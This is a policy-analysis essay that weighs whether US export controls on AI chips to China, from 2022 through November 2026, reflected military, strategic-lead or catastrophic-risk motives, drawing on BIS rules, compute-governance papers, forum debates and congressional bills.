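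The texts had drafters in common, but that does not show where the ideas came from. "Dual-use" has been an export control term for decades, and researchers at Stanford introduced "foundation model" in 2021. The practice of sorting models by their dangerous capabilities came more from people who worried about catastrophe. In July 2023 a group of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. "Capabilities of concern" expresses a similar idea in milder words. By autumn 2023, though, AI companies and several governments were also talking this way, so an official could have picked up the phrase without sharing the fears of the people who popularised it.

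### Two questions for the public

The overlap is clearest in the requests for comment at the end of the October 2023 rule. BIS asked what further regulations it might need for cloud companies whose customers use their services to develop large foundation models with potential capabilities of concern. It suggested that these might be models above certain thresholds of parameters, training compute or training data. It also asked the companies how they would recognise a customer who was training such a model.

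The request addressed a gap in the controls. BIS had just restricted chips for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud service. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS raised the possibility of "know your customer" requirements, which would make providers check who was using their machines. In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, President Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets.

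The attention to the model was new. The wording of the request is not limited to Chinese customers, and a threshold of training compute applies regardless of nationality. Biden's executive order took a similar approach but limited it to foreigners. It told Commerce to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Commerce published a proposal along those lines in January 2024.

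BIS's other question is harder to explain as a response to evasion. BIS asked for technical ways to stop restricted chips from working together in large enough numbers to train large models of concern, and offered to exempt chips with such a feature. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with one another but no faster than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the set. Each chip might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key in tamper-proof hardware. A buyer could then train small or medium-sized models but could not easily combine many sets to train a very large one.

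An official who wanted the largest possible lead over China would have had little reason to invite this proposal. Medium-sized models are commercially valuable, and the exemption would have let China buy chips that BIS had just restricted. An official focused on military use might also have hesitated, since a set of 256 fast chips could be quite useful to an army. The proposal makes most sense if the main danger comes from the largest models and smaller ones are tolerable. It is also recognisably a form of compute governance, and resembles Khan and Flynn's earlier plan to keep China as a customer and attach conditions to the sales, except that the condition would have concerned model size.

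There are more ordinary explanations. American companies were about to lose billions of dollars in sales, and a technical exemption might have recovered some of those sales. In another question, BIS asked for help limiting the controls to chips that would raise concerns for training large-scale AI, so it may just have been looking for a narrower control. And the hardware limit would have applied only to exports.

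### Which explanation fits which change

If officials were mainly closing loopholes, their changes should target the ways buyers and sellers had got around the October 2022 rule. If they were responding to the success of ChatGPT, the changes should show more attention to large models and to chips that had seemed too weak to matter. If advocacy about catastrophic risk influenced them, the changes should include limits or procedures that depend on how dangerous a model is. Signs of concern about accidents or about developers outside China would make the evidence for that influence stronger.

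The loopholes explain most of the binding changes. BIS removed the link test because Nvidia had designed around it, and added the density test to stop the next obvious workaround. The headquarters rule, the longer list of countries and the restriction on Chinese-owned data centres abroad all address the evasion that BIS described. So does a new warning sign for chip factories. BIS told them to look more closely at orders from companies based in China or other embargoed countries for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI chips. The government would have had reason to make all these changes even if it had not known about ChatGPT, although it might have taken longer.

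ChatGPT is a better explanation for the second tier. BIS could have dealt with the A800 and H800 by keeping the limit of 4,800 and dropping the link test. It went further because buyers with enough money could still train large AI systems on weaker chips. That concern carries more weight once companies are spending billions on such systems. The designers had believed in scaling since 2020, so they may have wanted this tier earlier, in which case ChatGPT would have helped them persuade everyone else. The second tier was also mild. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year under the new procedure, so it evidently thought much of this trade would continue under supervision.

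ChatGPT had made foundation models familiar, and the military argument gave BIS a reason to mention them in the rule. People concerned with catastrophic risk probably influenced the phrasing too, since they had helped establish the practice of classifying models by dangerous capabilities. The cloud request draws on the same practice and also responds to a loophole. The influence of people concerned with catastrophic risk is the best available explanation for the question about exempting chips that limit the size of a model, because neither evasion nor excitement over ChatGPT would have suggested such an exemption. The only evidence for that influence is the content of the idea, since nobody has publicly identified who proposed it.

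Another request from BIS also points to the military-use motive. BIS worried that ordinary commercial data centres were becoming powerful enough to meet its definition of a supercomputer. It asked how it could restrict the machines that support foreign government agencies while leaving out those "strictly involved in the commercial sector". Someone who wanted to hold back China's whole AI industry would have been glad to restrict both. The chip ban, however, makes no exception for civilian buyers. This tension suggests that BIS officials still disagreed about, or had not decided, how much of China's commercial computing to restrict.

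## Do the controls look like rules written to prevent an AI catastrophe?

Read literally, the controls do not look like rules written to prevent an AI catastrophe. BIS restricted chips based on their computing power and the buyer's nationality, and did not consider how carefully anyone trained their models. This design best fits the motive of keeping a strategic lead over China, and it fits the motive of limiting military use nearly as well. But someone who feared an AI catastrophe might still have accepted a China-only rule in 2022 because no better option was available. People with that fear disagreed about whether the controls helped, and they would also disagree about whether China reaching AGI first would itself be such a catastrophe.

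### What each motive predicts

An official worried about what anyone could do with a powerful model would have no reason to restrict chips for only one country. In October 2022 BIS restricted advanced chips for China alone, and it added other countries a year later mainly because chips might pass through them to China. India was not among them. CSET (2024), in a comment on the second rule, noted that the Indian cloud company Yotta had ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and planned to order 16,000 more, and that exports to India needed no licence. US officials therefore did not have to ask what Yotta's customers would train. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, the first 16,000 chips would take about six months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's executive order required American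 developers to report to the government.

The lack of limits on developers at home shows little, since export controls could not have imposed them, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did show concern for American industry. In October 2023 it wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership, and cited the Export Control Reform Act's statement that national security requires the country to keep that leadership. It had shown a similar preference in 2022 in its treatment of "deemed exports". American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but BIS exempted such releases from its new licence requirement for advanced chips. A Chinese engineer at an American chip company could therefore go on working without a new licence. Because American chip companies depend on foreign engineers,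 the exemption fits a wish to keep those companies ahead better than it fits an overriding fear that knowledge will leak to the Chinese military.

Safety practice is a fairer test, because BIS could have considered it when reviewing licences. It was willing to examine a buyer's conduct. For chip factories in China with American or partner-country owners, it promised to weigh the level of technology, the customers and the factory's compliance plans. For the weaker chips that companies could export after notifying BIS, it required a written purchase order and barred sales for military use. Officials did not ask in either case whether a buyer tested its models for dangerous abilities or guarded them against theft. They could have asked this of buyers in the Gulf, whose applications they generally expected to approve. There were few agreed tests to require, though. In January 2024 CSET still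 knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern", a phrase BIS had used, and noted that a model's abilities can change between rounds of training.

All three motives give officials a reason to restrict cloud access, since a customer who rents a chip can train the same model as one who owns it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left cloud access open in both rules. When a commenter warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, BIS answered that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. The obstacle was partly legal, because BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, which its controls on goods, software and technology do not cover. It also regarded the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter.

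When BIS asked the public about cloud companies that host the training of large models, CSET saw two aims in the question. The first, stopping Chinese companies from renting controlled chips, matched the rest of the controls. The second was to monitor large models trained by anybody, which CSET thought went far beyond BIS's stated aims for its export controls and belonged with the broader AI policy in Biden's executive order. Several of the people who designed the controls had worked at CSET, and its analysts evidently did not read the existing rules as a general safety policy. They also suggested that if judging models proved too hard, BIS could treat all large ones alike and decide by the user, so that a Chinese company would cause more concern than a British one. A policy that started with dangerous models might therefore still have ended up sorting developers by nationality.

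BIS also did not restrict trained models in 2022 or 2023, and it first restricted their weights in January 2025. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. The delay is hard to explain under any of the motives, but hardest under concern about catastrophic risk, because an official with that concern would fear dangerous models themselves.

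BIS exempted consumer hardware but made no exception for hospitals, universities or safety researchers who wanted the best data-centre chips. That fits an official who wants to hold back Chinese AI in general without disrupting unrelated trade. BIS let exporters sell weaker chips to civilian buyers but not to military ones, which is what an official with the military-use motive would recommend. An official with the catastrophic-risk motive would be more likely to exempt small-scale training, whoever did it, but BIS only asked the public about that idea.

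| Design question | Military use | Strategic lead | Catastrophic risk | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Restrict China and routes to it | Restrict China and other rivals | Restrict everyone | Restricted China, then routes to it |
| Developers at home | Leave alone | Leave alone or help | Include | Left alone |
| Safety practice | Ignore | Ignore | Make it a condition | Ignored it |
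| Cloud access | Close to military users | Close to China | Monitor for all | Left open |
| Trained models | Keep from the military | Keep from China | Restrict by danger | Left open |
| Exempt uses | Verified civilian uses | Products of little use for training AI | Small-scale training | Exempted consumer products; allowed civilian sales of weaker chips |

The rules do not clearly match the catastrophic-risk prediction in any row of the table. The rows on cloud access and trained models should count for less, because BIS's rules there did not fit the predictions of any of the three motives. The other two motives lead to different predictions mainly about civilian buyers of the best chips, and BIS refused to allow sales to those buyers.

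### Settling for China

The main objection to this comparison is that it holds the rules to a standard nobody could have met. Export controls were available and could slow at least some developers. An official who feared a catastrophe might have settled for that, hoping that American companies would use the extra time to make their systems safe and that the government would keep its control over the chip supply so it could impose stricter rules later.

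*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had put the argument about extra time in mathematical form. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

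When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team and e is enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3. That would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would gain by overtaking.

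If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent, higher than before the controls. These numbers are invented, and real governments and companies do not behave so neatly. But the model shows how two people with the same fear could disagree about the controls if they differ on whether the controls did more to widen the lead or to increase enmity.

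The objection makes the table weaker evidence that officials did not privately fear a catastrophe, but it does not make the table evidence that they did. An official who feared a catastrophe and settled for slowing China would write the same rule as one who only wanted the US to stay ahead.

### The argument for governing compute

The idea of keeping control of the chip supply for later use comes from compute governance. The fullest statement of it is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues published in February 2024. They compared compute with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy and send anywhere. Compute is easier to detect, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre that draws a lot of power. Suppliers can also physically withhold it. Regulators can count chips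 and measure what they do, and very few companies can make them.

Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments could use compute to see who is developing what, to direct resources towards beneficial projects, and to enforce rules against reckless or malicious developers. They said governments already used compute in policy, for example through export controls, but thought such efforts realised only a small part of its potential. They also warned that badly designed compute policies could threaten privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

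Yonadav Shavit had described a way to enforce such rules in March 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* He wanted countries to be able to verify one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could later check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a hidden stock. China would have to agree to the inspections, whereas BIS could block chip sales without China's consent.

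Both papers came after October 2022, so neither can have influenced the first rule, but parts of the argument are older. Tim Hwang examined how chips and their supply chains might affect the future of AI in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and Heim wrote a series of posts in 2021 on compute as a tool of governance. The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. The rule's drafters could have known the basic claim, though not the detailed proposals.

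Khan and Flynn of CSET proposed restricting China's chip supply in April 2020, on military and economic grounds. The Cairo Review says that people concerned with AI misuse in general turned their attention to China around 2021 and 2022. Those dates do not fit very well, because a case against China already existed alongside the general argument.

A ban can also weaken compute governance in the long run. Once China has replaced American chips with its own, the United States can no longer count the chips China uses or withhold them.

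### How people who feared catastrophe judged the controls

A week after BIS released the first rule, poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what it meant for existential risk. The author, whom the EA Forum's *Export controls* page lists as Stephen Clare, was surprised by how strong the policy was and how directly it affected AI progress. His surprise is some evidence against a broad campaign for the controls among effective altruists, since campaigners are not usually surprised by a policy they asked for, though a few well-placed officials could still have acted without telling anyone.

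poppinfresh did not reach a verdict. Cutting trade might make war more likely, although he found the evidence that trade keeps the peace surprisingly mixed. War might also become less likely, if the most dangerous moment is when one great power overtakes another and the controls postponed that moment. He wondered too whether the dispute would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on pandemics and climate change.

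Readers who replied disagreed. One expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years and thought this was good in itself, because OpenAI and DeepMind had invested in safety and he knew of no major Chinese group that professed to worry about existential risk from AI. Another replied by citing principles the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, which called for avoiding a malicious AI race and for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. A third predicted that Beijing would conclude it was in an arms race and invest more. A fourth doubted that the kind of transformative AI discussed on the forum had even partly motivated officials.

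The reader who welcomed a slower China also saw drawbacks to the controls. He pointed out that the United States could no longer use chip sales to press China on safety standards. He also thought it would probably be better to lose Taiwan than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percent. Few officials in Washington would have agreed. Someone who puts existential risk first can hold very different foreign policy views from most American officials, even when both favour slowing Chinese AI.

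More than two years later, in January 2025, the forum post *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* reported that there was still a lot of confusion about the controls among people who cared about AI safety. Its author thought the controls were worth the diplomatic damage only if restricting compute gave the United States a decisive advantage. The post also cited Jeff Ding, a scholar of technology and great-power politics, who argued that if AI does not change society significantly within ten years, the controls will only have split the supply chain, antagonised China and removed ways to govern AI jointly. The case for the controls is therefore much stronger for people who expect powerful AI soon.

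People also disagreed from the start about how the controls would affect Chinese chipmaking. A reader of the October 2022 post cited CodeGeeX, a language model trained entirely on Huawei's chips, as a sign that China was building alternatives. Someone replied that TSMC had made those chips in Taiwan but no longer could. According to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone by 2023, about five years after TSMC began producing that class, but China struggled to make enough of them. CSET explained that restrictions might speed up China's progress, because Chinese developers who lose access to foreign computing turn to domestic chips, and a larger base of users helps the designers improve both the chips and their software. CSET made this argument against limits on cloud access, but it also applies to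 a ban on chips.

McGuire argued in 2026 that the chip shortage would hurt China more as models grew. If he was right, the American lead would widen, but this would make AI safer only if American developers used that lead to work on safety, and BIS did nothing to make them do so.

The Cairo Review was harsher about the effect on cooperation, arguing that no safeguards could work globally without China's government and companies, and that American policy was blocking agreement on them. It also warned that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips. The risk to Taiwan is plausible but hard to test. The claim about cooperation seems too strong, at least for 2023. China signed a joint declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley summit that November, about two weeks after BIS had tightened the controls, and in February 2025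 it presented its own AI Safety and Development Institute in Paris. These steps are still far from a binding agreement, and resentment over chips could still prevent one.

### Is losing the race to AGI an AI risk?

Many supporters of the controls feared that China would reach AGI first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted both extinction and any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential as existential. A dictatorship that used AGI to make itself impossible to overthrow would qualify, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. The harm would be global and irreversible, and it would depend on AI far more powerful than any that existed in 2022. On this view, an official who restricted chips to prevent such a dictatorship was acting on concern about AI risk, even if the official also wanted America to win.

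The best reason not to call the fear of coming second a concern about AI risk is that it disappears if an American company builds transformative AI first. The physicists who urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research were afraid that Germany would build the bomb first, and few people would describe the Manhattan Project as a nuclear safety programme. An official afraid of coming second also wants American developers to hurry, while one afraid of losing control of AI wants them to slow down, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system nobody can control. One reader of the 2022 post thought it would be extremely bad news if the US government believed in transformative AI and wanted it to happen.

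The same person can hold both fears. According to the Cairo Review, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", but by 2025 he strongly supported winning that race. He may have changed his mind, or come to think that a clear American lead was the safest outcome left. A person's support for the controls therefore doesn't show which of the two fears was stronger.

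Whether the controls look like rules written to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how AI risk is defined. If it means harm from advanced AI regardless of who builds it, the design of the controls shows almost no sign of such concern. If it also includes accidents that a careless Chinese developer might cause, or that a close race might provoke, the rules are consistent with the concern but would look the same without it. If it includes a rival's permanent dominance through AGI, the officials who extended the controls from chipmaking tools to AI chips were probably acting largely on concern about AI risk. But under that last definition, such concern is hard to distinguish from the wish for a strategic lead, so asking which of them produced the controls has little meaning.

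## What do the later rules and reversals show about motive?

In January 2025 BIS restricted AI models for the first time and set limits on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped both measures before they took full effect. It kept the ban on selling China the best AI chips, although it agreed to let China buy a chip more than three times as powerful as the 2023 limit. The administration showed little interest in catastrophic risk, and it dropped the parts of the policy closest to that motive while keeping most of the parts that rivalry explains. This is good evidence that rivalry can sustain the controls, but much weaker evidence about why the US adopted them.

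### Reports on foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department first tried to regulate the training of models in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report the name and training run of any foreign customer who might use their servers to train a large model that could help with cyber attacks. Commerce would set the technical criteria for these models and update them as the technology changed.

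BIS justified the proposal mainly by pointing to hackers who rent American servers, use them to steal secrets or threaten infrastructure, and move to other servers before investigators can identify them. It added that hackers could also rent computing power to train models that would assist or automate their attacks.

The proposal was closer to the catastrophic-risk motive than any of the chip rules in two respects. It covered all foreign customers, so a cloud company would have to report a British start-up as well as a Chinese one, and the duty to report depended on what the model might be able to do. It also fits one of the main uses Sastry and colleagues saw for compute, which was to let governments find out who is developing what. An official who only wanted to slow China down would have gained more from refusing Chinese customers than from collecting reports on customers from every foreign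 country.

But the danger BIS described was a hacker using a capable model. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had mentioned models that evade human control, but its instructions on foreign cloud customers referred only to cyber attacks. As in 2022, officials probably chose reasons that suited the legal power they were using. Commerce was relying on emergency powers that President Trump had invoked in January 2021 against foreign hackers. Those powers let it regulate cloud services, which BIS did not think its export control law covered.

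### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. The rule favoured eighteen close partners and capped the computing power that many other countries could receive. Smaller buyers could each import chips with a combined processing score of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that wanted to build large data centres could apply for a special status, which came with conditions on access and security.

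BIS also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) that the control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, and that BIS would review export applications with a presumption of denial.

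The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* used the standard formula, calling the controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was more specific. It warned that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyber operations and conduct mass surveillance.

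The dangers on this list were familiar, but officials had changed how they described them. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had argued that advanced computing helped China design weapons. In October 2023 it still described its aim as restricting China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities". By January 2025 the White House was treating the AI system as the source of the danger and identified its users only loosely, as "adversaries" and "countries of concern". Misuse had become a reason to restrict models everywhere. The White House's stated reasons still left out accidents and loss of control, and the first goal it listed was for American technology to underpin the world's use of AI, which is a goal about strategic lead.

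The control on model weights shows the influence of risk arguments more clearly than anything else in BIS's rules. Its threshold depended on how much compute was used to train a model, not on whether a foreign military might use it. But officials who wanted to preserve the US lead in AI would also want to stop rivals from copying the best American models, so the control fits both motives. The exemption for published weights fits the catastrophic-risk motive less well, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. BIS may have thought that no published model was yet capable enough to pose that risk.

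Some critics have since blamed the rule on AI risk advocates. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), attributed the rule to a broad process involving many agencies and expected the concerns behind it to keep motivating officials under Trump. That forecast looked wrong within four months, but somewhat more accurate by the end of 2026.

### What Trump's officials dropped in 2025

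Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with most of the Diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS kept the older chip controls in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Exporters still needed licences to send advanced chips to China, to most of the Middle East, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent company.

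BIS tightened its guidance on China at the same time. It warned that using advanced Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend line "risks violating" American export rules. It also told exporters to be suspicious of cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese businesses, since the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The officials who dropped the control on model weights were evidently still worried about Chinese companies owning powerful models.

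One would expect this pattern from officials who cared about rivalry and were unmoved by arguments about dangerous AI in general. But the parts they dropped were also the newest and the most likely to annoy allies and cost American companies sales outside China. A government that took catastrophic risk seriously might have dropped some of them too, to protect those sales.

US policy on the H20 is harder to explain by any security motive. The Biden administration had left the chip unrestricted because it fell just under the export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the restriction, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). An administration with no interest in catastrophic risk had therefore restricted the chip more tightly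 than its predecessor. By August it was approving sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, although the H20 was no less useful to the Chinese military than it had been in April.

Washington was also willing to trade away a control that would have made it harder for companies on the Entity List to evade restrictions by buying through subsidiaries. BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on a listed company to any business it owned at least half of. In November 2025 BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of trade negotiations with Beijing, as the law firm K&L Gates reported in *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

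### The H200 and the price of a lead

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

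The H200 scores 15,832, about 3.3 times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule starts to require a licence. AMD's MI325X scores 20,919, so close to the new threshold of 21,000 that BIS very probably set that threshold to fit chips already on sale.

Applicants had to show that their exports would not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An American laboratory had to test samples to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Buyers had to screen the people who would use the chips remotely, and the ban on military uses remained. Officials were now willing to examine a Chinese buyer's security and customers in some detail, but none of the conditions concerned the safety of the models that the buyer would train.

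BIS said the change was needed to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", and that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a weaker form of Sullivan's strategic-lead motive. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. The decision therefore roughly restored the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

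Officials concluded that selling China the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow its effort to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument in 2020. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Trump gave a simpler reason. He said the United States was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value" (quoted in Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). The government would collect its share as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States. That may explain why BIS eased its policy only for chips exported from American territory to users in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for the same chip shipped to China from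 another country. Routing the chips through the United States also allowed for testing, so the tariff may not be the only reason for the requirement, but the route has little to do with what the Chinese army could do with an H200.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the whole amount, it raised about $600 million, which is not much by government standards. A government that thought each sale strengthened an enemy's nuclear programme would be very unlikely to approve the sales for that sum. The officials who approved them either thought the military danger was small or thought the sales would help preserve the American lead.

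Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", citing nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. BIS had made the same arguments in October 2022, when it also cited military-civil fusion as a reason to distrust promises about civilian use. Under the January 2026 rule, it accepted such promises again, with some checks. Concern about military use now had less influence over chips of this class, though it was still strong enough to block more powerful ones. Nvidia had asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, and the administration never agreed.

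### What reached China

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Nvidia had not yet delivered any and that the buyers held back after receiving guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted its companies to use domestic chips, and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States.

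Beijing later let in small quantities of H200s. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s would need nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a single company could train a model of the size whose weights BIS had tried to protect in January 2025. But by the time these chips arrived, the leading American developers were using systems of more than 100,000 chips.

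About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Washington had approved far more H200s than Beijing would accept, so the small number on the mainland is a poor measure of American caution.

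### What members of Congress argued

Congress tried several times to limit the president's freedom to allow chip sales. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it amid White House opposition. In December Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have extended the existing restrictions for more than two years. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes both bills and a quarrel among Republicans over a third.

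That third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, came from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It would give Congress 30 days to review and block an export licence for advanced chips, much as it can with weapons sales, and would require BIS to refuse licences for anything more powerful than the H200. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that criticised the bill for limiting Trump's authority. Mast replied that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to the president, but that he himself advised against them.

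The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, targets smuggling by requiring exported chips to reveal their location and exporters to notify BIS if a chip turns up in the wrong place. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* supported the bill, citing an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Someone interested in compute governance might also want location tracking, because it could help a government enforce other rules later. But the Atlantic Council based its argument on military use and diversion to adversaries.

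By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final text. The White House had commented on the bills and added provisions to one of them, but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

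Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the most vocal advocate of sales to China. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, called for its passage, and Ricketts cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

AI accidents and uncontrollable systems were much more familiar in 2026 than in 2022, so legislators could have used them to argue for the chip bills without sounding strange. In their statements that November, the sponsors cited smuggling, espionage and China's access to chips. A senator who privately feared a loss of control might still have chosen those arguments, because a spy scandal was more likely to win votes that month. But the safety debate had not visibly changed the public case for restricting chips.

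### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against Chinese companies renting restricted chips in other countries, a practice it had left unrestricted since 2022. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will give companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to a combined processing score of more than 12 million. The National Law Review calculated that 758 H200s would exceed the limit. BIS also began to require licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass chips on.

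According to *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS justified its new rule by saying that advanced computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support sophisticated cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and upset the military balance of power. These reasons are close to those the Biden administration gave for the Diffusion rule, although the new rule formally rescinded that one and removed its control on model weights.

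BIS also now refers to AI as "super intelligence", following the administration's general usage. Writers on AI risk use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but BIS uses its term for the AI its chip rules ordinarily address, so the change is weak evidence about motive.

One exemption is better evidence of motive. BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its visitors. The exemption does not cover any system that generates new text, images, video or software. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips without a licence to decide which shoes to display, but needs a licence to use them for a chatbot, even though both uses are civilian. This distinction fits an effort to keep China behind in the most capable kinds of AI better than it fits a concern only with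 military buyers, although generative models are easier to adapt to military work.

The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so it does not apply to a foreign customer, even a Chinese one, who trains a dangerous model on an American cloud company's servers there. The 2024 proposal would have required the company to report that customer. The gap has a legal explanation, since BIS writes export rules and chips in a US data centre have not left the country. Still, the government closed off a foreign route to computing power for Chinese companies without adopting the reporting system from which it would have learned what foreigners were training in the United States.

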